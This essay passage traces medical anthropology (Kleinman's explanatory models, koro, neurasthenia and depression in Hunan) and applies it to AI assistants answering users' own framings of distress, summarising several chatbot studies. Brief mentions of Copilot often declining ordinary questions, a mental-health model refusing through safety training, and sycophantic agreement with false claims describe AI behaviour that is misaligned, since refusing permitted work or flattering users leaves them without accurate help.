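# Whose Categories Should an AI Assistant Use When a Person Describes a Problem?

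## Illness, diagnostic manuals and the categories a language model starts from

Medical anthropology studies how people in different societies understand sickness, whom they go to for help, and what they count as recovery. Much of it concerns what happens in clinics when a patient describes a trouble in one vocabulary, the clinician thinks in another, and somebody has to decide which will guide the treatment. Anthropologists and psychiatrists have argued since the 1970s about when the clinician should turn the patient's account into a diagnosis. The same decision now comes up in conversations with AI assistants. A user brings a framing, which is an account of what the problem is, what caused it and what would help. The language model has default categories, which are the kinds of problem, cause and remedy it uses unless something in the conversation leads it to use others.

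Suppose someone types, "my nerves have been attacking me since the funeral." An assistant could translate this into clinical terms, saying that it sounds like panic attacks, which are common after a bereavement, and that a short course of therapy often helps. It could adopt the user's terms, agreeing that nerves do attack people after a death and suggesting rest, company and whatever the family usually does to calm them. It could use both vocabularies, mentioning that a doctor might call these attacks panic, asking who in the family knows about nerves, and adding that chest pain needs a check whatever the attacks are called. Or it could ask what happens during an attack, what the user thinks brought it on, and what has helped before.

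All four approaches can go wrong. Translation may misidentify the attacks, and it may lose a person who wanted to talk about a death and was told about a disorder instead. Adopting the user's terms could leave a heart problem unexamined. A bridge is wrong if the two words it links don't name the same thing, so someone should check that first. A person in the middle of an attack may want something other than questions, even if asking them seems to take little effort.

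### Disease, illness and the patient's explanation

Disease is a disorder as a clinician classifies it, while illness is the trouble as the sufferer experiences and understands it. In *Disease and illness* (1977), the psychiatrist Leon Eisenberg wrote that patients suffer illnesses and doctors diagnose and treat diseases. Either can occur without the other. High blood pressure can cause damage for years before a person feels ill, and *Culture, Illness, and Care* (Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good, 1978) put the share of visits to doctors for complaints with no ascertainable biological basis at half.

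One of their patients had both. A 33-year-old Cantonese-speaking man came to Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston with tiredness, dizziness, back pain, insomnia and a 20-pound weight loss. The medical workup found nothing. He denied any emotional trouble and, like his family, blamed "wind" and "not enough blood", which he traced to overindulgence with prostitutes on a trip to Hong Kong. The psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive syndrome, listened to the man's explanation, gave the psychiatric one in detail, and agreed to prescribe medication because the patient thought talking would not help him. All his symptoms cleared on antidepressants. The man thanked the psychiatrist but maintained that he had never had a mental illness, that the pills perhaps worked against wind, and that the Chinese herbs he had been taking all along might have helped too. He had a point about the herbs, because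 nobody can tell from one recovery which of two treatments produced it. Agreeing to prescribe medication probably did matter, because he had already given up on the hospital's medical clinic, where staff explained almost nothing to him, and he came close to dropping out of professional care altogether.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, also followed people who sought treatment at a healer's shrine in Taiwan. Nineteen came over three nights, and twelve gave follow-up interviews. Ten of the twelve called the treatment effective, although one of those ten had no change in symptoms and another had become significantly worse. The two who called it a failure were the only ones with severe acute disorders, a kidney infection and depression. The sample is very small, but this split is what we would expect if the healer was treating illness and not disease. The patient whose condition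 worsened still reported feeling better, which suggests that users' ratings may be an unreliable way to judge an assistant.

Kleinman uses the term "explanatory model" for the set of beliefs that a patient, a family or a clinician holds about one episode of sickness and its treatment. In *Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture*, Kleinman (1980) lists five topics a model may cover: the cause, the onset, what is going wrong in the body, the likely course, and the treatment. He also proposed a rough score for how much two models differ. Each topic scores 0 for agreement, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 2 for a major one, for a total of 0 to 10. If a patient believes that a ghost hit him and his doctor suspects an infection, the score for cause is 2. If one suspects a virus and the other a bacterium, it is 1. Scoring again after the consultation would show whether the two models had moved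 closer.

In the message about the funeral, the user describes the onset and hints at a cause, but doesn't mention the expected course or the treatment they want, which an assistant would need to know most. Kleinman wrote eight questions to elicit such missing information, including "What do you call your problem?" and "What do you fear most about your sickness?" He also warned that patients' models are often vague and change frequently, and that patients often hide them for fear of ridicule.

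People of the same nationality can also explain the same symptoms differently. In *Explanatory models of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression among Afghan refugees*, Brea Larios, Sandal and colleagues (2022) interviewed 27 Afghans in Norway about a fictional person with symptoms of PTSD or depression. Women tended to attribute the symptoms to domestic problems and the treatment of women, and men to the strain of adapting to Norway, though the younger men mostly cited what had happened before and during the flight. Several of the women used the words "depression", "stress" and "trauma", in Norwegian or English. A single "Afghan view" would have misdescribed most of the participants. They were discussing a fictional person, however, often through an interpreter, so their answers may differ from what they would tell a doctor about themselves.

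### Borrowed categories and local expressions

Kleinman uses the term "category fallacy" for applying a diagnosis developed in one culture to people in another without checking that it means the same thing there. He later worked through the problem with neurasthenia patients in Hunan. The historical article *Transcultural Psychiatry* (2021) gives the example of the psychiatrist Julian Leff, who took a Western list of emotional concepts to non-Western communities and found that their languages had a less differentiated set of terms for them. His error was to conclude that the speakers themselves were less psychologically differentiated. Their languages may have had many words for states that the list left out, and a list based on those words might have made English speakers seem less differentiated.

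An idiom of distress is a locally understood way of expressing suffering, whether or not the person has a disorder. Punjabi speakers in the English town of Bedford talk of a "sinking heart". Lane and Smith (2018), in *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain*, report that the phrase covers both sensations in the chest and longing for absent relatives. They also describe research in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, in which Keys, Kaiser, Kohrt and colleagues identified 17 such idioms, more than half of them about the head or the heart. Health workers there treated these as physical complaints and did not ask about the people and homes their patients had lost.

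So a clinician can miss an idiom by taking it literally, even without using a psychiatric label. An assistant that answered the message about nerves with a paragraph on nerve damage would make the same mistake as the Haitian clinics.

### Koro and the culture-bound syndrome

In the older usage, a culture-bound syndrome is a pattern of symptoms that people recognise as a sickness only in particular societies. Pow Meng Yap, a Malaysian psychiatrist who trained in England and worked in Hong Kong, introduced the term. *Historicizing transcultural psychiatry* (Delille and Crozier, 2018) traces it to his papers of 1962 and 1967. His leading example was koro, which he described as a state of acute anxiety and partial depersonalization (a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's body) in which a man becomes convinced that his penis is shrinking and fears his own dissolution (Yap, 1965, *Koro*).

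Doctors had disagreed about koro for decades by then. In 1897 Van Brero, writing about cases from South Celebes, called it a peculiar obsessional illness, and in 1934 Van Wulfften Palthe called it an unusual anxiety neurosis. Traditional Chinese medicine explained it as a bodily imbalance. Delille and Crozier observe that psychiatrists turned koro into a psychiatric case by dismissing that explanation and speaking of deluded beliefs, even where the older explanation meant more to the patient. According to Crozier's *Introduction* (2018) to a reprint of Yap's first paper in the field, Yap's classification challenged some of his predecessors' ethnocentric assumptions. Yet Yap, too, was looking for something universal beneath the local form.

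The main dispute is whether culture-bound syndromes have anything universal beneath them. One view is that the underlying disorders are the same everywhere and culture shapes only how they appear. Taijin kyofusho, a Japanese fear of offending other people by one's appearance or smell, may then be social phobia in a society that cares a great deal about group harmony. Scientific American's *Foreign Afflictions* calls this reading plausible, but says koro may differ enough from Western disorders to deserve its own criteria. Levine and Gaw (1995) argue in *Culture-bound syndromes* that the word "syndrome" itself wrongly implies specific disease entities, when many of the items on the lists are explanations of illness or idioms of distress.

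Some evidence on koro favours the separatists. A case report from the United Arab Emirates, *A Koro-Like Presentation of Somatic Delusional Disorder in a Young Male* (2025), compares classic koro with similar fears in places without the tradition. Where people share the belief, koro comes on suddenly, often passes quickly and can spread as an epidemic. Elsewhere the fear tends to be chronic and to accompany another condition, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder or schizophrenia. If culture shaped only how the condition is expressed, its course should not differ so much where the tradition is absent. These may also be two unrelated conditions that share a theme. *Unveiling Koro's diverse conceptualizations across cultures* (Seabra, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) still found no consensus on how to define or classify koro.

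In *Are culture-bound syndromes as real as universally-occurring disorders?*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper (2010) argues that a syndrome can sometimes be classed both as a distinct kind and as a variant, depending on the purpose. She compares syndromes to igneous rocks, which all form from magma but have large crystals if they cool slowly and small ones if they cool fast. Geologists find it useful to distinguish these kinds. Similarly, a syndrome that culture has formed out of a general vulnerability to distress could be just as real and as worth naming, while still counting as a variant for other purposes. She also draws a caution from botany. Brambles hybridise so freely that specialists recognise a new species only if it has spread over an area about 50 kilometres across. Some local syndromes may likewise be too short-lived to list in a diagnostic manual.

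Whether the man with the wind disorder could have been depressed without feeling low depends on whether a diagnosis names a set of symptoms or a cause. If "depression" means a low mood and the symptoms that usually accompany it, a patient who feels no low mood can hardly have it. If it means whatever underlying process usually produces the low mood, he can. But diagnosing by cause requires a correct theory of causes, and Cooper says plainly that many of the world's theories of disease must be wrong, along with the categories that depend on them, and she does not exempt Western medicine.

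Western diagnoses can also be criticized as culture-bound. The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere, whom Lane and Smith cite, argued that many of them would look that way to people from another culture. Kleinman recounts, for example, that "nostalgia" was among the most common psychiatric diagnoses of the American Civil War but had vanished by the start of the twentieth century. White, Fay and colleagues (2022), in *Communication about distress and well-being*, point out that none of the nine examples in the current American manual's glossary of cultural concepts is an English term, which leaves the impression that English speakers' disorders, unlike other people's distress, are not shaped by culture.

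The objection is a good argument against treating Western categories as the neutral background, but a much weaker one against any particular diagnosis. Kuru, a fatal brain disease, occurred among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea because they ate their dead. That practice was local, but the disease was caused by a prion, an infectious protein, whatever anyone there believed.

### What the manuals are for

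Most of the diagnoses that a Western clinician or a chatbot is likely to use come from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which also covers physical diseases. They exist so that a word like "depression" means roughly the same thing in two hospitals. A shared label helps a clinician choose a treatment and tell the patient what to expect, which can be a comfort, as *'The medical gaze'* (2021), an article on psychiatry in Ireland, notes. It also lets researchers compare rates of a disorder between countries.

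The DSM relies largely on lists to make diagnoses uniform. Its entry for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. One must be low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause distress or impairment. Rules like these can make a diagnosis reliable, meaning that two clinicians who see the same patient reach the same answer. Reliability differs from validity, which requires the label to pick out a real condition whose cases share a cause, a course or a response to treatment.

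Clinicians can agree about who meets a diagnostic rule even when the rule doesn't identify a disorder. If a rule counted a widow as disordered for still weeping every day a year after the funeral, two trained clinicians would agree almost perfectly about who met it. They would agree just as well in a town where widows are expected to weep for two years, even though the rule would then count widows as disordered for following local custom.

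The current text of DSM-5 includes a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder, which requires the reaction to exceed the norms of the person's own culture. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* (2024) finds this safeguard too weak, because the manual treats the diagnosis as valid beyond the dozen or so countries where anyone has studied it and leaves clinicians to judge norms they may not know. Evidence from other countries is missing, and further studies could support or undermine the diagnosis there.

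Questionnaire wording also causes problems. A widely used American depression questionnaire includes an item about feeling that you "could not shake off the blues" even with your family's help. White and colleagues mention its use in northern Uganda, in the Luo language. Translators can put such a sentence into Luo and back into English and still not know whether it measures the same thing in both languages. Even tiredness is hard to diagnose with the same criteria everywhere. *Biomedical markers and psychiatric morbidity of neurasthenia spectrum disorders* (2008), a study of four clinics in India, started from the view that the extra criteria for fatigue disorders are useful where doctors devised them but miss cases elsewhere. It therefore screened patients only for clinically significant fatigue or weakness.

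In 2013, DSM-5 replaced "culture-bound syndrome" with "cultural concept of distress", a broader term that covers syndromes, ways of expressing distress, and explanations for it. It also added an interview about the patient's own view of the problem, but it still defines diagnoses by lists of criteria.

### How a language model comes by its defaults

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, not given a list of disorders. What it produces after "my nerves have been attacking me" therefore depends on what tended to follow similar sentences in that text. In English, much of this text presumably comes from health services, psychology sites and people who have read them. Conversations in which relatives discuss nerves at home are scarcer, because few people write them down.

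Developers then adjust the model with human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and trains the first directly on the comparisons. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, argue that both methods are limited because raters choose from a small set of options. If one candidate answer diagnoses panic disorder and the other generalised anxiety, raters cannot choose a reply about nerves.

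Models may also go through safety training. One form of it, Constitutional AI, gives the model written principles such as harmlessness, has it criticise and revise its own answers, and then trains it on the revisions. This can reduce harmful or offensive answers, but it seems unlikely to widen the model's categories, because the model reviews its answers with the same categories it used to write them. Training a model to recommend professional help to people in distress is a sensible precaution, but it also leads the model to treat the trouble as one for professionals before the user has explained anything. Haghighi and colleagues base their argument on how the methods work; they did not train a model with and without each stage to see which one narrows its answers most.

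They use "ontology" to mean the basic assumptions about what exists, and so about what one can think or talk about. They drew up 14 questions with help from GPT-3.5 and put each one once to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Bard. The paper appeared in April 2025, but these models are several generations old. The tests probably date from around the start of 2024, because Copilot took that name only in late 2023 and Google retired the name Bard in early 2024.

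Bard and GPT-4 answered the question "What is a human?" by discipline, with biological, cultural and other definitions, but both started from a separate biological individual. All four chatbots offered alternatives only on request. Bard, for example, described humans as interconnected beings only after being told to consider non-Western views. When the chatbots listed schools of thought, they named Western ones individually and rarely labelled them "Western", but they mostly grouped others under labels such as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". One exception was a specific mention of Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology. Copilot often declined to answer, and once replied that as a language model it did not exist in any ontology.

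The researchers call the exercise a probe, and it supports only limited conclusions. They took one answer per question, which doesn't show how much a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and none of the questions came from a person with a health problem. A chatbot's account of its own assumptions is also weak evidence about them, because it produces that account in the same way as any other text. The difference between what the models offered unasked and what they could produce when told to is stronger evidence. It suggests that other framings were in the training text but seldom surfaced. On that basis the researchers doubt that more varied data would be enough, which seems right, and conclude that prompting a model to take up other ontologies is not an effective solution either, though fourteen questions to models of that age can't settle whether prompting works.

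### Words, goals and facts

If a model does not raise a user's categories itself, someone has to decide how far it should adopt them when the user does. Deference means letting the user's framing determine the answer's words, goal or factual assumptions, and an assistant can defer on one of these without deferring on the others. It defers on words when it says "nerves" because the user did. It defers on the goal when it tries to help the user get through the forty days of mourning without an attack in front of the family, where a clinician might have aimed for a lower anxiety score. It defers on the facts when it accepts that nerves, and not the heart or the thyroid, are causing the attacks.

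The psychiatrist in Boston let the patient go on speaking of wind and adjusted the treatment to what the patient would accept, but he never agreed that wind was the cause.

Words and facts are not always so easy to separate. *Culture, Illness, and Care* also describes a 60-year-old woman recovering from heart failure in the same hospital, who kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed. The ward called for a psychiatrist. Her doctors had told her she had "water in the lungs". She was the daughter and the wife of plumbers, so she pictured her chest with two pipes leading out of it and was trying to drain the water through them. The doctors had chosen an everyday phrase to help her, and she had drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. Asking her what she was doing and then explaining the anatomy with diagrams resolved behaviour that had looked bizarre. She would have gone on vomiting if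 the staff had deferred to her account of the facts out of respect.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Using the word "nerves" is not sycophantic, and neither is helping with the user's chosen goal, unless that goal will hurt them. The risk is mostly that the assistant will agree with a false factual claim. It can acknowledge that the attacks are frightening and that the weeks since the funeral have been hard without agreeing that nerves explain a pain in the left arm.

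## Neurasthenia or depression: patients in Hunan and language models today

Someone who complained of bad nerves to a doctor in China around 1980 would probably have been diagnosed with *shenjing shuairuo*, or neurasthenia, which means a weakening of the nerves. Psychiatrists, general doctors and patients all used the term for some mixture of tiredness, headaches, dizziness, poor sleep, poor memory and irritability. The American physician George Beard coined the English word in 1869 for what he saw as a disease of modern city life. The medical anthropologist Hsuan-Ying Huang writes in *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* that the diagnosis reached China in the early twentieth century, most likely through Japan, and may have caught on because it resembled "deficiency", a core idea in traditional Chinese medicine. It was also a key diagnosis in Soviet psychiatry, which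 helped its standing in China after 1949.

The American Psychiatric Association dropped neurasthenia from DSM-III, the 1980 edition of its manual. Doctors in Chinese clinics rarely diagnosed depression. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* (2001), a review of research on Chinese patients, reports that during one week at a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Hunan, doctors diagnosed depression in 1% of patients and neurasthenia in 30%. Kleinman went to Hunan in 1980 to compare the two diagnoses.

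### The hundred patients

In *Neurasthenia and depression*, Kleinman (1982) describes 100 patients with neurasthenia at the psychiatry outpatient clinic of Hunan Medical College in Changsha. They were men and women, from adolescents to the middle-aged, who had mainly physical complaints. Kleinman interviewed them and checked their symptoms against the DSM-III criteria. Eighty-seven met the criteria for major depressive disorder. Anxiety disorders were also common, and 44 patients had a previously undiagnosed chronic pain syndrome, so at least 31 patients had both depression and chronic pain.

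DSM-III, like the current manual, required either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure for a diagnosis of depression. The 87 patients must therefore have acknowledged at least one of these when asked, even if they had come about headaches. A patient could qualify without feeling sad. Kleinman has since written that many depressed Chinese people report boredom, discomfort, inner pressure, pain, dizziness and fatigue rather than sadness.

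The depressed patients took tricyclics, the antidepressants that doctors commonly used before Prozac. Kleinman judged that 70% improved substantially and 87% at least somewhat. A smaller share cut down on seeking help, and a far smaller share felt less impaired socially or thought that related problems, such as those at work, at school or in the family, had eased. Many patients still felt that their trouble was there even though their symptoms had mostly improved, the reverse of what Kleinman had seen at the shrine in Taiwan, where some people called a treatment effective although their symptoms were no better.

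The drug results are weaker evidence for the diagnosis than they look. There are no placebo figures to compare them with, and tricyclics also relieve some kinds of chronic pain and make people sleepy. A patient with headaches and insomnia could have improved on tricyclics without having been depressed.

Kleinman concluded that for three-quarters of the patients, the social meaning and uses of the illness chiefly concerned work. A recognised sickness might, for example, help someone ask for lighter duties or a transfer away from a hostile supervisor. Medication that relieved the person's fatigue would not resolve the problem with the supervisor.

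Politics also played a part, because the Cultural Revolution had ended only four years earlier. Kleinman's 1986 book on the Hunan research contains 13 case histories. Hsuan-Ying Huang notes that six are about people harmed by the Cultural Revolution through interrogation, public humiliation, banishment to the countryside or the forced separation of families. Kleinman later told interviewers that he had meant to study survivors of those years from the start but could not admit it at the time. The political side of his findings is therefore a little less independent than if he had come across it by chance.

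Arthur and Joan Kleinman's *Suffering and Its Professional Transformation* (1991) retells a case that Arthur Kleinman first published in 1986. A worker in his late twenties had chronic headaches and dizziness. At twelve, he had found a slogan against Mao in his schoolyard and reported it. The police accused him of writing it, questioned him for hours without letting him use a toilet, and took him away again the next day until he signed a confession. Thousands cursed and spat at him as he walked through the town in a dunce cap, and he then did a year of hard labour. He told his mother that he had written the slogan, because he feared that the truth would bring them both more trouble, and she died believing he had. He associated the burning in his head, the dizziness and the exhaustion with a sense of injustice. He could talk about it only to his wife, and he was afraid that the party would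 expel him if anyone found out.

The Kleinmans say that this man had depression, and he described himself as hopeless and ashamed. The diagnosis seems accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything he wanted a listener to know.

### A safer name or a different complaint

On one reading, the patients in Changsha had the same disorder as depressed Americans but had good reasons not to call it depression. During the Cultural Revolution, Maoists regarded depression as a sign of wrong political thinking, and Mao had declared psychology "90 per cent useless". A diagnosis of weak nerves didn't carry that political risk or suggest insanity. Sing Lee, a Hong Kong psychiatrist quoted in the 2001 review, called neurasthenia a "social mantle" for distress, which protected people from denunciation and stigma. If he is right, a doctor who accepts the name out of politeness may leave a treatable condition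 untreated.

Later research gives this reading some support. *The structure of the symptoms of major depression*, a study of Han Chinese women with that diagnosis, found that their symptoms grouped together in much the same way as in Western samples. But the researchers recruited all their patients through psychiatric treatment centres, so the result doesn't establish whether people who went to a herbalist for headaches had the same condition.

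The Hunan finding can also be read the other way. The 2001 review notes that defenders of the Chinese system could equally say that many cases of DSM-III depression are really neurasthenia. A psychiatrist from Changsha who used the Chinese diagnosis in a Boston clinic would have found many depressed patients who were tired, sleepless and irritable. Overlap between the two categories can't show which one is real. Kleinman warned about the category fallacy, the error of assuming that a borrowed diagnosis keeps its meaning, and his warning applies to his own reclassification. Patients' response to drugs is supposed to settle the question. Lee remarked that Chinese doctors were impressed because depression responded to antidepressants, while "no drug has ever been labelled as anti-neurasthenic". But drug companies partly decide how a drug is labelled, and the patients who improved had come in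 with neurasthenia.

On the opposite reading, calling the trouble depression loses what the complaint was about. The Kleinmans took this view furthest in two mid-1990s articles, summarised by Hsuan-Ying Huang. They treated dizziness as the body's memory of a social order that had collapsed, and as a silent form of criticism where open criticism was dangerous. Two Chinese psychiatrists who had worked with Kleinman, Derson Young and Shuiyuan Xiao, had already attacked the Hunan study in 1993. They accepted that social problems accompany mental disorder, but insisted that psychiatry should study individuals scientifically, and they found "more error than truth" in the work. Kleinman replied that they didn't understand medical anthropology, hinted that politics had shaped their rebuttal, and compared the debate to a struggle session, a form of public denunciation used in the Mao years.

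He may have been right about the pressure on them, but that doesn't answer the objection. The claim that dizziness is a form of criticism is hard to test, because a patient's agreement would confirm it but a denial might only reflect fear. The 1982 results are a better argument, because some patients felt that their main problems remained after their symptoms had improved. These results don't prove the diagnosis wrong, since antidepressants don't fix problems at work or in a marriage for American patients either, but they suggest that many patients had come for more than treatment for a disorder.

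By 1991 the Kleinmans were themselves uneasy about this kind of interpretation, and wrote that it is not "morally superior to anthropologize distress, rather than to medicalize it". An anthropologist who interprets a man's headaches as resistance also replaces his account with a professional one. The worker with the forced confession cared about the injustice, the shame and the danger of exposure, not a theory of symptoms.

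Kleinman's conclusion in 1982 was more moderate than either reading. He proposed that neurasthenia is a way of being ill that biology and culture shape together, and that it may go with depression, another disease, or an accepted way of expressing distress. A doctor would then have to find out which it is in each case. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, add that "somatization", the usual word for expressing distress through the body, can refer to several things. A patient may talk only about headaches because he thinks doctors treat headaches, because it isn't safe to admit to sadness, or because the headaches are most of what he feels.

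### How depression spread in China

Many Chinese psychiatrists took the Hunan study to mean they had been misdiagnosing their patients. They had been cut off from colleagues abroad for three decades and were anxious to catch up. From the mid-1980s, according to Lee, academic psychiatrists began to give up neurasthenia for depression "with alacrity". In a 1999 article, he attributed the change to their eagerness for an international, DSM-based psychiatry, drug companies' promotion, and a growing tendency to treat suicide as a medical matter. The study had set out to describe a Chinese form of illness, but it helped remove the diagnosis of neurasthenia from the best Chinese hospitals.

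The Chinese diagnostic manual CCMD-2-R still kept *shenjing shuairuo* (neurasthenia) as a category, next to a simple "depressive syndrome" without subtypes. Kleinman, responding to Lee in 1999, suspected that ordinary clinics and patients still used the old term widely. He regretted what might be lost with it, but thought that underdiagnosis of depression might be the more pressing problem because depression can be treated.

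The surveys suggest that he had reason to worry. In 1993 researchers questioned 19,223 people in seven regions of China and found only 16 (0.08%) who had ever had an affective disorder, the group that includes depression. *Patterns and correlates of major depression in Chinese adults*, a study of 512,891 people in 2004–2008, found that 0.7% had had a major depressive episode in the past twelve months alone. The methods and age groups differ, so the gap doesn't measure a real increase in depression. In the later study, only about 15% of those with an episode had sought help.

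The word neurasthenia has outlasted the diagnosis. In Hong Kong, Chinese medicine adopted it after psychiatrists had discarded it, as Chan (2024) relates in *Commercialising everyday distress*. In Taiwan, it still influences how the public understands physical symptoms of distress, according to *Psychosomatic medicine, consultation-liaison psychiatry, and integrated care in Taiwan* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Chinese word for depression has taken on some of the political meaning that critics expected it to lose. The term "political depression" began to circulate online in 2019 and spread during the pandemic as a name for the helplessness people felt under the zero-Covid policy. Hsuan-Ying Huang sees it as a popular return to Kleinman's question about the political causes of illness. This weakens the argument that a psychiatric label must remove the politics from a complaint, since people can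 put it back. But Xiaoka, the activist whose organisation made the term known, complained in 2022 that it had become a label that only describes something.

### A fixed ranking of symptoms

Language models are trained on text about both neurasthenia and depression. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models reproduce the contrast that Kleinman's study made famous, with more physical symptoms in East Asia and more emotional ones in the West. They asked each model to pick one, three or five symptoms for a person with depression who was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. The model chose from a list of 14 symptoms, five of them physical, or somatic. In half of the tests, the prompt included an explicit instruction to consider the person's culture. They ran each test 100 times.

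The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four small open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also tried MentaLLaMA, which had extra training on mental health data, but left it out because it failed to give usable answers, apparently due to its safety training.

Their measure was the share of somatic symptoms that a model chose for the Eastern personas minus the share it chose for the Western ones. A model that chose somatic symptoms 40% of the time for Eastern personas and 35% of the time for Western ones would score 0.05. With English prompts, only three of the 30 combinations of model and test conditions produced the expected pattern, and in all three the model could choose just one symptom. When it could choose three or five, the differences were mostly between 0.03 and 0.05 in either direction.

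Then the researchers wrote the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. Scores rose in 15 of the 30 combinations. Only DeepSeek's model showed a statistically significant improvement, and GPT-4o did worse throughout. The team compared Eastern personas in local languages with Western personas in English, so the comparison mixes any effect of the persona with any effect of the language. A prompt in Chinese about an American would have helped to separate them.

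The models mostly chose the same few symptoms for everybody. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that every model chose the symptom every time it could.

| Symptom | English prompts | Local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness, low energy | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Depressed mood | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Loss of interest | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Anger and irritability | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Sleep disturbance | 0.15 | 0.20 |
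| Poor memory | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Suicidal ideas | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The other seven symptoms scored between 0.02 and 0.14. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a fixed hierarchy of symptoms often overrides the cultural cues, and suggest that the hierarchy reflects how often each symptom appears in the training text. When they removed nationality from the prompt, the choices resembled those for the Eastern and Western personas about equally. On this measure, the default person with depression is not particularly Western, and the top-ranked symptom is physical.

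The list is Western, though. The researchers took it from a dataset based on DSM-5, and it includes neither headache nor dizziness, so even a model able to reproduce exactly how Kleinman's patients described themselves could not have done so with this list. The prompts also assumed depression, which patients and doctors in Changsha would have disputed. The low score for suicidal ideas may come from safety training, as the researchers suggest, or the models may only have picked more typical symptoms first because they were limited to between one and five choices.

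The expected answers are also open to question. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between East and West depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. They nevertheless suggest that chatbots could emphasise physical symptoms for users from Eastern countries. A chatbot that did this would be guessing from a user's nationality when it could ask the user. Four of the five models that gave results have only seven or eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer, much stronger models may know more about cultural differences, but they could still rank symptoms in the same way if they learn that ranking from their training text.

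### The same posts in Chinese and English

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same questionnaires in Chinese and in English. Psychologists use these questionnaires to measure stigma. One asks, for instance, whether seeing a therapist would make the person feel inferior, and is scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more stigma. On it, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20. Most of the other questionnaires showed a gap in the same direction, though often a small one. On one of them, Qwen3 scored 3.30 in both languages.

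A chatbot doesn't see a therapist, so these scores are best taken as a sign of which attitudes the training text in each language makes likely. The researchers asked every question 100 times on a setting that keeps a model's answers nearly constant, so the repeats add little information and probably make the significance tests look stronger than they should. When they allowed more variation, GPT-4o's smallest difference reversed slightly, its next smallest shrank, and the larger ones held.

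The models were then given two practical tasks. The first was to spot stigmatising content in conversations about a person with mental health difficulties. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen3's rate fell further, from 54.7% in English to 44.1% in Chinese. Neither model raised significantly more false alarms in one language than in the other.

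The second task was to rate social media posts for minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. GPT-4o was right on 44.6% of posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 on 44.7% and 41.7%. The gaps between languages are modest, but both models rated more posts too low in Chinese. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen3 the numbers were 46 and 17. The drop in Chinese was largest for posts whose correct rating was moderate or severe. Both models tended to rate the milder posts too high, but less so in Chinese.

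For a person in serious trouble, an answer in Chinese might therefore convey less urgency than an answer to the same message in English. This inference rests on posts that people wrote in English and software translated into Chinese. A second translation method gave broadly the same pattern, so one poor translation is not the whole explanation. Still, the translated posts describe depression as Americans do, only in Chinese words. People who think and write in Chinese may mention a headache where an American would mention despair, and the models might do better or worse with them. Xu and Hu also tested only two models, at one point in time, and updates can change a model's behaviour.

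Both teams chose mental illness as the subject before any model answered, so neither experiment shows what happens when the user arrives with a different diagnosis.

### Answering a user who has neurasthenia

Suppose a user writes in Chinese that they have had *shenjing shuairuo* for years, sleep badly and get headaches, and asks what to take for it. The user might be a retired worker who was diagnosed at a hospital in 1985, a shopkeeper in Hong Kong who knows the word from Chinese medicine, or a student who finds it easier to write than "depression".

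The assistant should use the user's word. Immediately replacing it with "depression" would be a somewhat risky guess. Even at a psychiatric clinic, 13 of Kleinman's 100 patients did not meet the criteria for depression, and the proportion could well be higher among people who choose the label themselves. Using the word doesn't commit the assistant to the theory that the user's nerves are weak. If the user asks whether they are, it should say that doctors have not found such a weakness, but that the exhaustion is real.

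Before suggesting remedies, the assistant should ask when the headaches and tiredness started, what was going on then, what the user has already taken, and what the symptoms prevent them from doing. It should also ask whether the user has felt low or lost interest in things they used to enjoy, since 87 of the patients in Changsha acknowledged one or the other. If the user has, it should ask plainly about thoughts of suicide. Xu and Hu's results are a good reason not to judge severity from the tone of the message. Years of headaches and tiredness also call for a medical check, because anaemia or a thyroid disorder can cause some of the same symptoms.

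If the answers point to depression, the assistant should say so. Without that name the user can't look up the treatments or decide whether to try one, and most of Kleinman's depressed patients improved on medication. The assistant might write that many doctors today would consider depression in someone with these symptoms, that treatment often helps with the sleep and the tiredness too, and that the user can go on calling it neurasthenia. In Chinese, it should choose the term for depression carefully. Lee pointed out that the usual translation of "major depression", *zhongxing yiyuzheng*, means "severe depression", so a model that uses that term could tell someone with a fairly mild disorder that they are gravely ill.

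Some users will reject the suggestion that they may have depression. Kleinman writes that many Chinese immigrants in the United States find a diagnosis of depression "morally unacceptable and experientially meaningless". The assistant can let them consider the suggestion and still help with sleep, headaches and deciding when to see a doctor. It should bring up depression again if they get worse.

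The assistant should also pay attention to what the user says about their life. If the headaches began when a new manager arrived, the user may want help asking for a transfer, whether or not they also start treatment. And if they mention what happened to their family in 1968, the assistant should let them talk about it without telling them that their dizziness is a protest.

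## Ataque de nervios and the interview that asks for the patient's own account

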